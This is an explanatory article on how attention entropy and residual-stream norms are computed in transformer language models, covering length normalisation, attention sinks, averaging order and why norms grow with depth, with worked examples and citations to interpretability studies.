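# Attention entropy and residual-stream norms as measures of what a transformer computes at each layer

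## The residual stream, attention and the two measurements

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers compute two numbers at every layer, attention entropy and the residual-stream norm. Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head, one component of the layer, spreads its weight over the tokens so far. The residual-stream norm is the length of the vector that the network holds for a token at that layer. Plotting either number against layer number gives a curve called the layer profile. Researchers have interpreted these curves as stages of processing and as warnings that an answer is wrong.

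### One token through one block

A transformer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, assuming one token per word. A lookup table turns the last token, "is", into a vector of learned numbers called its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have more than ten thousand in a large one. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the residual stream. Each token has its own residual stream.

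The layers come in blocks, and each block holds two sublayers, attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the stream of token $i$ after block $\ell$. In the design that most current models use, the pre-norm transformer, one block does this:

$$a_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_1^{\ell-1}), \ldots, \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$m_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell})\big)$$

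$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The block normalises a copy of the stream, runs attention on the copy and adds the result to the original. Then it does the same with the MLP. Only attention passes information between tokens, since the MLP works on each token's vector separately. After the last block, a final normalisation and a matrix called the unembedding turn the stream of "is" into one score per vocabulary entry. The model converts those scores into probabilities, and "Paris" gets the highest if the prediction is correct.

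An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update "is", the head takes the dot product of the query of "is" with the key of each token up to and including "is" itself, and divides it by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights:

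$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(s_{it})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The outputs of the heads sum.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while its values and output matrix separately determine what it copies from them. Attention entropy depends only on the queries and keys. A head can therefore have low entropy and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, if it concentrates its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

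### Where the normalisation sits

RMSNorm, the common variant of normalisation, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Making the vector ten times longer therefore leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations on the grounds that it can be folded into neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That scaling depends on the vector's norm, so a study of norms has to account for it.

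In a pre-norm block, the next sublayer receives the direction of the stream without its length. The length still affects how far a new contribution can turn the stream. A sublayer that adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream turns it by about 27 degrees if the stream has length 20, but by only about 6 degrees if it has length 100. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) base their tentative explanation of why norms rise with depth on this effect.

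Other designs put the normalisation elsewhere. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, set out the three main ones, here for a single sublayer $F$:

| Design | Update | What happens to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\mathrm{Norm}(x + F(x))$ | Each sublayer rescales it |
| Pre-norm | $x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | Its length is free to grow |
| Peri-norm | $x + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$ | It can grow, but by contributions of controlled size |

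Early transformers used post-norm. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes pre-norm as the prevalent choice and lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as peri-norm models. Any report of a norm profile therefore has to name the architecture. In a post-norm model the curve is nearly flat by construction, and differences between a Gemma 2 curve and a Llama curve partly reflect where each model places its normalisation layers.

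### Two numbers from a forward pass

Attention entropy is computed for one head and one query token, as minus the sum of each attention weight times its logarithm. If a head puts all the attention weight from "is" on "France", the entropy is zero. If it spreads the weight evenly over the five tokens, the entropy is log 5, or about 1.61 with natural logarithms. The residual-stream norm is the Euclidean length of the residual-stream vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 1,024 attention entropies and 32 norms for every token, so a published curve is nearly always an average.

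Much of the appeal of attention entropy and residual-stream norms is that they are easy to compute. Both can be calculated from any forward pass, meaning a single run of the text through the network, and need no training or labelled data. The usual alternatives take more work. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) first trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of the models they studied. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. The team used it to find features that are more active when a model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly. They then proposed the norm as a substitute that doesn't require the autoencoder.

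Claims for attention entropy can be just as ambitious. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) presents it as "a direct measurement of attention uncertainty and contextual focus". *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses it only as a source of hypotheses, and warns that a low value neither identifies what a head attends to nor implies better performance. The first point follows from the definition of entropy. If all of a head's attention weight moves from "France" to "capital", the head copies from a different word, but its entropy stays at zero.

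### Three quantities called entropy

Researchers also use the word for at least two other things, so it is easy to apply a result about one to another by mistake.

Output entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. It is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. Researchers also compute it at intermediate layers by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream there, a technique called the logit lens. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) do this at every layer for each token a model generates. They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model widening its set of candidate tokens, and a fall as pruning it. Consistent with this, changes in entropy tracked changes in the number of tokens needed to cover 60 per cent of the probability, with rank correlations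 between 0.74 and 0.88 in four models.

Entropy profiles also differ by task. Ali and colleagues gave models 2,400 prompts built on short children's stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words or extract its main idea. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the three tasks from the entropy profiles with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random case of the right class above a random other case, so guessing gives 0.5.) In a separate experiment, the profiles distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs about as well, at 0.98 to 0.99. This makes the task result harder to interpret, because the profiles come from the generated text, and a word count and a continued story differ in form as well as in the work they require. The task experiment included prompts with scrambled stories, which controls for the wording of the input but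 not the form of the answer.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same lens to the attention output $a_i^{\ell}$, the MLP output $m_i^{\ell}$ and the stream itself at each layer, which gives 84 numbers for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. A small classifier trained on these numbers separated hallucinated from supported answers with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 across three models and four question-answering datasets. It beat ICR Probe, the strongest earlier detector tested, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The attention-output reading is the entropy of the vocabulary distribution that the attention output decodes to, which is different from attention entropy. If a head places all its weight on one token and copies over a vector that decodes to an almost flat distribution, its attention entropy is zero but the entropy of the decoded distribution is high.

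Matrix-based entropy concerns the whole prompt at once. Stack the stream vectors of all tokens at one layer into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, and compute

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Matrix-based entropy is zero when five token vectors lie along a single line, and log 5 when they have equal length and are at right angles to one another. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) defines it through the eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$, which are the same $\sigma_j^2$, and interprets low values as compression, meaning that a few directions account for most of the token vectors. Because the singular values are squared, longer vectors count for more, and a single very long one can pull the entropy towards zero. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues,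 2025) uses this measure alongside attention entropy, and calls a head's average attention entropy the mixing score.

Zhang and colleagues correlated several layer-wise measures from the last quarter of layers with the entropy of the model's final output. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was +0.32 for attention entropy, −0.32 for the output entropy of those layers and +0.63 for the norm. Swapping one "entropy" for the other would therefore reverse the conclusion. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that output entropy jumped from token to token, with a standard deviation larger than its mean in all four models, while attention entropy showed no comparable spikes.

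### What a change in the curve could mean

Suppose that attention entropy at layer 20 is higher on mathematics problems than on trivia questions. The model may be processing the two differently in some way that deserves the name reasoning. But the mathematics problems may also just be longer, and an even spread over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 6.9 where an even spread over ten has 2.3. They may come with answer options or symbols that the trivia questions lack. Or they may end in a different token, which matters because many studies take their reading at the last position. When the curve changes, has the computation changed, or only the prompt's format, its length or the token at which someone read it? (In a trivial sense any new input changes the computation. The interpretive claims are about the kind of processing, and they need more than that.)

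These problems arise in practice. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 24 benchmarks by a related quantity, the share of near-zero entries in the stream at the last token of the question, averaged over the lowest layers. Correcting for prompt length barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original). Appending the same short "Answer:" line to every prompt, so that all of them ended in the same token, lowered the correlation to 0.37. Much of the apparent difference between benchmarks therefore came from their final tokens.

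The natural way to control for confounders is to match inputs, holding length, format and final token fixed while varying only the property of interest. *When Context Misleads* (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing each head's attention entropy across conditions that differ in how well a text coheres, in studies built around the words "again" and "too". The differences appeared mostly in middle to late layers. A researcher can also test whether a suspected confounder explains the result. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses attention entropy to sort tokens during reinforcement learning, checked whether entropy was a stand-in for position by training on only the first or the last fifth of each response. Neither reproduced the effect of sorting by entropy, which is decent evidence that position doesn't explain it.

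But even a perfectly matched comparison shows only a correlation. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they describe associations, because they did no activation patching (copying an internal state from one run into another) or ablation (removing or zeroing a component). Such interventions can show that something in the network affects the output or the curve. For instance, when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues zeroed a single MLP contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the drop in matrix-based entropy they wanted to explain largely disappeared.

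Interventions also need careful interpretation. Ali and colleagues skipped the blocks with the largest rises in output entropy while models answered multiple-choice questions, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from skipping random blocks. In the Llama models, skipping the one block with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. That block clearly matters, but skipping it removes everything it adds to the stream, and the rise in entropy may be only a by-product of whatever the model needed from it. A sharper test would change only the measured quantity. This is awkward for the norm, because scaling up the whole stream of a pre-norm model at some layer leaves the next sublayer's input exactly the same. The scaling can have an effect only because later contributions then change the stream's direction less.

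## How attention entropy is computed and what moves it

In symbols, the attention entropy of one head for query token $i$ is the Shannon entropy of its weights:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

A weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and $e^{H_i}$ is the effective number of tokens attended to. For example, attention spread evenly over about 20 tokens has an entropy of 3 nats.

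A softmax produces the attention weights, so their entropy depends on the gaps between the scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the entropy unchanged, but doubling every score widens the gaps and lowers it. The entropy also depends on how many tokens are available to attend to and how much of the weight goes to a single token, usually the first. Changes in either are easy to mistake for a change in what the head is doing.

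### Length and the normalised version

The entropy at position $i$ is at most $\log i$, which a head reaches when it spreads its weight evenly over all $i$ tokens. This maximum rises from 4.61 nats for the 100th token to 7.60 for the 2,000th. Averaging over positions doesn't remove the dependence on length. A head that always spreads its weight evenly has a mean entropy of 3.64 nats over a 100-token text and 5.91 over a 1,000-token text. Raw values from prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

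The first studies of attention entropy largely avoided this problem because they used BERT, a transformer in which every token attends to the whole text in both directions, so the maximum entropy is the same for every token in a text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens through the model and averaged the entropy of each of its 144 heads. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly, typically giving no word more than 10 per cent of the weight, which implies an entropy of at least 2.30 nats. In the last layer, the average entropy was 3.89 nats for the query [CLS], a special token at the start of the text whose vector BERT uses for predictions about the whole input. For a 128-token text, where the maximum is 4.85 nats, that means broad but uneven attention, whereas for a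 49-token text it would mean a perfectly even spread.

The usual correction divides by the ceiling, where $N$ is the number of visible tokens:

$$H_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{H_i}{\log N}$$

The normalized entropy runs from 0 to 1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses it by default because it removes the increase in raw entropy that comes simply from having a longer context. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) needed it in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables instead of text. One of their datasets gave each head 4 positions to attend to and the other gave it 35, so the maximum raw entropy differed between them by a factor of about 2.6.

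Dividing by $\log N$ removes the effect of length for a head that spreads its weight evenly across all visible tokens, but introduces one for a head that doesn't. A head that always splits its weight equally between four tokens has a raw entropy of 1.39 at any length. Its normalised entropy is 0.5 with 16 visible tokens and 0.25 with 256, so the head appears to become more selective as the text goes on. A study that compares prompts of different lengths should report both versions, and ideally match the lengths as well.

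### The weight on the first token

Many heads in trained language models put most of their attention weight on a token that carries little content, usually the first one. This token is called an attention sink, and the weight on it can hide large differences in how a head attends to the rest of the text.

For example, two heads might each see 100 tokens and put 0.9 of their attention weight on the first. If head A spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99 tokens and head B puts all of it on one of them, their entropies are 0.785 and 0.325 nats, both low compared with the maximum of 4.61. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one raises head A's entropy to 4.595, the maximum for 99 tokens, and lowers head B's to 0.

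A short derivation explains this. Let $s$ be the weight on the first token, and write every other weight as $A_j = (1-s)B_j$, where the $B_j$ are the rescaled weights and sum to one. Then

$$H = -s\log s - \sum_{j>1}(1-s)B_j\big[\log(1-s) + \log B_j\big]$$

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The function $h(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$ is the binary entropy, the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $s$ and $1-s$. $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the $B_j$. Both heads have $s = 0.9$, so $h(s)$ is 0.325 for each. The $H_{\text{rest}}$ term adds $0.1 \times 4.595 \approx 0.460$ for head A and nothing for head B.

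When the sink is strong, the factor $1-s$ is small, so even a large change in how the head distributes the rest of its attention has little effect on the total entropy. Small changes in $s$ have a large effect. If head A moves its weight on the first token from 0.90 to 0.92, its entropy drops from 0.785 to 0.646. To get almost the same drop with $s$ fixed, it would have to narrow its remaining attention from 99 tokens to 25. A researcher who has only the total entropy can't distinguish these two changes.

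Even after entropy is normalised for length, it can rise or fall as the context grows, depending on how the head's scores change. With 100 visible tokens, the first token needs a score about 6.8 above the others to get 0.9 of head A's weight. If the context grows to 1,000 tokens and the gap between the scores stays the same, the first token's weight falls to 0.47, because the softmax denominator now includes about ten times as many other tokens. Normalised entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.63. If the gap instead widens enough to keep the weight at 0.9, normalised entropy falls slightly, to 0.15.

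Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], a separator token that appears twice in each segment. Extending the formula to two tokens shows that, with half the weight on the separators, the average entropy can't exceed about 3.46 nats in a 128-token segment, however evenly the heads spread the rest over the other tokens. We would therefore expect a dip in the middle of BERT's layer profile from the separators alone.

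Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured attention entropy at successive checkpoints of OLMo 1B, an open language model. It fell sharply early in training and slowly afterwards. They fed the same texts to every checkpoint, so text length can't explain the fall. They interpret it as the model learning to focus on contextually important tokens. But a growing attention weight on the first token would also lower the entropy, and their total doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

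The obvious remedy is to report $s$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately. Reporting $H_{\text{rest}}$ alone would be misleading because a head with 0.999 of its weight on the first token could still have an $H_{\text{rest}}$ of 4.6, computed entirely from the remaining 0.001.

### Rényi, top-k and fixed-window entropy

Shannon entropy is one member of a family, the Rényi entropies, which differ in how much they count small weights. The 2-Rényi entropy is

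$$H_i^{(2)} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij}^2$$

The sum of the squared weights is the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to the weights are the same. It equals $1/N$ when attention is spread evenly over $N$ tokens, so 2-Rényi entropy has the same maximum as Shannon entropy, and it never exceeds the Shannon value. Squaring shrinks small weights to almost nothing, which keeps a long tail of negligible weights from inflating the result. It also means that when there is a strong sink, the weights outside it barely affect the measure. Heads A and B have 2-Rényi entropies of 0.211 and 0.198.

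Other variants restrict the calculation to a chosen set of tokens $S$ and rescale the weights inside it:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{t \in S} A_{it}}, \qquad H_i^{S} = -\sum_{j \in S} \tilde{A}_{ij} \log \tilde{A}_{ij}$$

Removing the first token is one way to choose $S$. Top-k entropy uses the $k$ tokens with the largest weights, so its maximum is $\log k$. Fixed-window entropy uses a fixed range of positions. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses the first 256, which gives a maximum of 5.55 for every token with at least 256 tokens before it.

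The choice of variant can reverse a comparison, as it does for heads A and B:

| Measure (100 visible tokens) | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.785 | 0.325 |
| Normalised by log 100 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| Top-10 entropy | 0.078 | 0.325 |
| Shannon entropy without the first token | 4.595 | 0 |

Head A is the more concentrated of the two by top-10 entropy, which includes only the 0.9 on the first token and nine weights of about 0.001. The calculation excludes the other 90 small weights, which made head A diffuse.

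The fixed window can also leave out the tokens a head attends to most. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, prompts could have up to 1,024 tokens and responses up to 8,192. For a token late in a long response, the first 256 positions contain the prompt or the opening of the response, but none of the text just before the token. A head that attends mainly to nearby tokens would have almost no weight inside the window, and rescaling would magnify the little it had.

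The study compares its normalised measure with raw, top-k and fixed-window versions. Under all four definitions, low-entropy tokens drew on fewer positions than high-entropy tokens. Statistics on how far away those positions lay were less stable across definitions. However, all four definitions keep the first token, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between low- and high-entropy tokens comes from differences in sink weight.

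### Averaging before or after the entropy

Researchers rarely report a single head's entropy for a single token. They average over heads, tokens and inputs, and the result depends on whether they average the entropies or the attention weights. Shannon entropy is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality applies. For $n$ heads with weights $A^{(1)}, \ldots, A^{(n)}$,

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} A^{(h)}\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} H\big(A^{(h)}\big)$$

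Averaging the heads' attention weights and then computing the entropy gives a value at least as high as averaging the heads' entropies. The two are equal only if all the heads have identical weights. At the other extreme, if a layer has 32 heads and each puts all its weight on a different token, the average of the entropies is 0. The entropy of the averaged weights is log 32, or 3.47, because those weights are spread evenly over 32 tokens. Averaging the weights first therefore makes the layer look diffuse even though each head attends to a single token.

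A shared sink narrows the gap between the average of the heads' entropies and the entropy of their averaged attention. For heads A and B, these values are 0.555 and 0.621. The gap is small because both heads put 90 per cent of their weight on the sink and differ only in how they distribute the rest.

The same inequality holds for averages over inputs. Gupta and colleagues call it incorrect to average attention matrices across a batch before taking the entropy, since this systematically overestimates the result. They are right if the aim is to measure how selective a head is on a typical input. The entropy of averaged weights is a legitimate measure of how widely attention spreads when heads or inputs are pooled, but it is a mistake to describe it as the selectivity of individual heads.

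Published studies use both orders. Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, average the heads before computing entropy. They use the entropy to decide when a model that takes in both images and text should reason step by step before locating an object. The table compares their method with four others.

| Study | Model | Order | Correction for length |
|---|---|---|---|
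| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | Entropy first, then average for each head | None; segments of at most 128 tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | OLMo 1B | Entropy first, then average over tokens, inputs and heads, then sum over layers | None; same texts throughout |
| Gupta and colleagues | TabPFN-2.5 | Entropy first, then average over queries and inputs | Divide by the log of the number of positions |
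| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | Qwen3-8B-Base | Average heads within one layer, then entropy for each token | Divide by the log of visible tokens |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average heads within each layer, then entropy, then average over layers | None; always 900 image tokens |

The totals in the OLMo study also grow with model depth because the study sums over layers, so they can't be compared between shallow and deep networks.

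Cho and colleagues tried both averaging attention across heads before computing entropy and computing each head's entropy before averaging. Both versions selected layers 23 to 25 and nearly the same threshold for switching on step-by-step reasoning, 6.21 nats with heads averaged first and 6.16 with entropies averaged. Scores on their segmentation benchmark differed by 0.3 points or less. This is good evidence that the order is unimportant for their method, but the result doesn't carry over easily to other settings. Entropy over 900 image tokens can't exceed 6.80 nats, so heads with an average entropy of 6.16 already spread their attention widely, and averaging them first could add at most 0.64. The difference can be much larger in a text model whose heads each pick out a single token.

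Their measure also covers only the weights on image tokens, rescaled to sum to one, so it is the restricted entropy above with $S$ as the set of image tokens. A value of 6.21 therefore describes how attention is distributed within the image, and would be the same whether the image received 90 per cent of the head's total attention or 2 per cent.

In the OLMo study, Kim and colleagues average before taking the entropy for one measure and take the entropy first for the other. The main measure, knowledge entropy, applies to the MLP layers. Each MLP output is a weighted sum of learned vectors, and they average the sizes of those weights over all tokens in the dataset before taking the entropy. A high value can therefore mean that each token draws on many vectors, or that each draws on a few and different tokens draw on different ones. Their attention entropy doesn't have this ambiguity because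 they compute it separately for each token. Both entropies fall during training, but they differ in how they are calculated as well as in which part of the network they measure.

### Which token, which value vector, how large an output

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, but it doesn't identify the tokens the head attends to. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on ListOps, a task made of nested operations such as finding the maximum of a list whose entries are themselves small problems. They made attention maps that hid BERT's special tokens and rescaled the remaining weights. In layer 6, numbers attended to the operator of their own bracket, while in layer 10 the most attended tokens tended to be the answers to the sub-problems. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token would have about the same low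 entropy in either case.

Entropy also gives no indication of whether the model needs the head. In TabPFN-2.5, Gupta and colleagues found two heads in the first layer with the same normalised entropy, 0.22, on a simple multiplication task. Removing one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer. Removing the other had almost no effect. They conclude that selective attention isn't sufficient for a head to matter. (They also describe it as necessary, which this comparison can't establish.)

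One reason for such differences is that the weights are only half of what determines a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, make the other half explicit. Let $f(x_j)$ be token $j$'s value vector after it has passed through the head's output matrix. The head then adds to the stream of token $i$

$$y_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

and token $j$'s share of this has length $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. This product is the norm-weighted attention. It is large only if the head both attends to the token and copies a long vector from it. In a pre-norm model, $x_j$ here stands for the normalised copy of the stream that the head receives.

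In BERT, attention weight and vector length were negatively correlated. Across 992 Wikipedia sequences, the rank correlation was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The [SEP] tokens therefore contributed little to the output despite receiving so much attention. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that attending to [SEP] might be a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. Their own evidence was that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to [SEP] had almost no effect on BERT's predictions.

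In BERT, rarer words also had longer transformed vectors. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Common words therefore contribute less mainly because their vectors are shorter. An analysis of attention weights alone, including their entropy, would miss most of this effect.

To apply norm-weighting to the two heads from earlier, suppose that $f$ has length 0.05 for the first token and length 1 for every other. The first token now contributes only 0.045 to each head's output, despite its weight of 0.9. In head B, the one other token contributes 0.1, more than twice as much. If we turn the contributions into shares and take their entropy, we get 3.79 nats for head A and 0.62 for head B. This recovers the difference that the sink had obscured, without requiring us to choose which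 tokens to exclude. Kobayashi and colleagues don't compute this entropy, but it can be computed from the quantity they define.

Norm-weighted attention is a better guide than the raw weights to where a head's output comes from, but it measures each contribution separately. When vectors point in different directions, the length of their sum is less than the sum of their lengths. Excluding the first token, the lengths of the contributions total 0.1 in both head A and head B. Head B has a single contribution of length 0.1, while head A has 99 small ones. If head A's vectors are at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of about 0.01. Measuring the size of a head's output therefore requires adding the vectors before taking the length.

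The MLP can also strengthen one token's contribution relative to another's when it transforms what attention has mixed together. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to the whole block in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*. Because the MLP is non-linear, its output doesn't split neatly into one part per token, so they used integrated gradients, which divide a function's output among its inputs. They compared the map of token contributions before and after each component, and scored the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps. Averaged over layers, the MLP scored 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, and the normalisation step they examined scored 0.27 and 0.38. The residual connection and normalisation also tended to weaken the MLP's changes. A block's attention weights, and any entropy computed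 from them, therefore describe an early stage of how that block combines information from different tokens.

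## How residual-stream norms are computed and why they grow with depth

In most pre-norm transformers, the norm of a token's residual stream grows from block to block on almost any text, so only a departure from the usual growth can be evidence about a particular input. How fast the norm appears to grow depends on which version of the norm a researcher plots and where in the block they measure it.

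### Norm, RMS and relative update size

Write $\lVert x \rVert$ for the norm of a token's stream vector $x$, which has $d$ entries. The root-mean-square (RMS) version of the norm is

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Within one model, the norm and RMS curves have the same shape. RMS is better for comparing models, because the norm also grows with the number of entries. A vector with an RMS of 1 has a norm of 40 in GPT-2 XL, where $d$ is 1,600, and 64 in Llama 3.1 8B, where $d$ is 4,096. Some researchers plot the standard deviation of the entries, which equals the RMS if the entries average zero.

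Neither version shows how much a layer changes the stream. For that, researchers use the relative update size,

$$r = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $u$ is the vector that a sublayer or block adds and $x$ is the stream just before the addition. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compute it separately for attention, for the MLP and for the whole block. The first two don't sum to the third, because the attention and MLP outputs can partly cancel.

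Later layers can seem to change the residual stream more or less than earlier ones, depending on whether the change is measured in absolute terms or relative to the stream's length. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B and found that the stream changed faster in later layers, accelerating most in the final third. Csordás and colleagues tested the same model on mathematics problems and found that blocks in the second half, except the last few, changed the stream much less relative to its length than blocks in the first half. Both results can hold if the updates get longer but the stream lengthens faster.

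### Where to measure the stream

Each block has two natural points for measuring the residual-stream norm, before attention and between attention and the MLP. Fernando and Guitchounts used both, which gave them 64 readings for 32 layers. A single reading per block would not show how the contributions of attention and the MLP differ.

The final normalisation matters more. If its learned gains are all 1, every vector leaves it with an RMS of 1, whatever its original length. In GPT-2 XL, every token would then have a norm of 40. If the last point on a curve is measured after this step, the curve can rise or fall abruptly at the end even though the last block did nothing unusual. This mistake is easy to make because, for many models, the widely used Hugging Face library returns a list of hidden states in which only the last entry is normalised.

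### Exponential growth in GPT-2 XL

In an early study of norm growth, Heimersheim and Turner recorded the residual-stream norm at every layer of GPT-2 XL. They used dozens of prompts that GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training text, plus a few of their own. They left position 0 out of the averages because the end-of-text token there has a far larger norm than the other tokens, and its norm follows a different curve across layers.

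From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer, which multiplies it by almost 5 over those 36 layers. The same rate over all 48 layers would multiply it by about 8.

In most of the other models tested, the norm also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew even faster in GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation of the residual-stream entries rose from about 2 to nearly 16 over 12 layers. But in some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell in later layers. This surprised Heimersheim and Turner, and it matters for their explanation of the growth.

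### The geometry of growth

Adding an update $u$ to a stream $x$ changes its squared length as follows:

$$\lVert x + u \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 + 2\,x \cdot u$$

Dividing by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ and taking the square root gives the growth factor for one layer,

$$g = \sqrt{1 + r^2 + 2rc}$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the update and the stream. The norm falls only if $c$ is below $-r/2$. An update at right angles to the stream always lengthens it, and so does one that points slightly against it. Hence, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, addition alone biases the norm upwards unless updates systematically oppose the stream.

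If every update has the same length and is at right angles to the stream, the squared norm rises by the same amount at each layer, so the norm grows with the square root of depth. Starting from a norm of 1, 48 updates of length 1 give a norm of 7. Exponential growth of 4.5 per cent per layer gives a similar norm of 8.3, so the total increase is a poor way to tell the two apart. They differ more at intermediate depths. After 12 layers, the norm is 3.6 with square-root growth and 1.7 with exponential growth.

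Exponential growth requires updates that lengthen along with the stream. How long they must be depends on their direction. Each of these updates produces growth of 4.5 per cent:

| Direction of the update | Length relative to the stream | Cosine with the stream | Turn in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | 30% | 0 | 17° |
| Partly aligned | 10% | 0.41 | 5° |
| Fully aligned | 4.5% | 1 | 0° |

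A norm curve alone can't distinguish updates at right angles to the stream from updates aligned with it. After 48 layers of updates at right angles, the original embedding is only 12 per cent as long as the stream, and the rest is new content. If all 48 updates are fully aligned instead, the stream still points in the same direction as the embedding and contains nothing new. To tell new content from amplified old content, a researcher also needs the cosine or angle between successive states.

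Heimersheim and Turner calculated how much the norm in GPT-2 XL would grow if the sublayer outputs were uncorrelated with the residual stream. The growth they measured was far greater than this, but far less than full alignment would produce. The outputs must therefore be partly aligned with the stream.

Fernando and Guitchounts found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where individual entries of the stream tended to keep their sign as they grew. They conclude that the model amplifies certain directions in later layers. However, they looked at the signs of entries averaged over 1,000 samples. Their result is evidence that the model amplifies a component common to all inputs, and that component may be unrelated to any particular input's content.

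### Why longer vectors don't disturb the next layer

A pre-norm sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so its output doesn't depend on the stream's norm. If the stream is scaled up by a factor of three, the output stays the same, and its size relative to the stream falls to a third.

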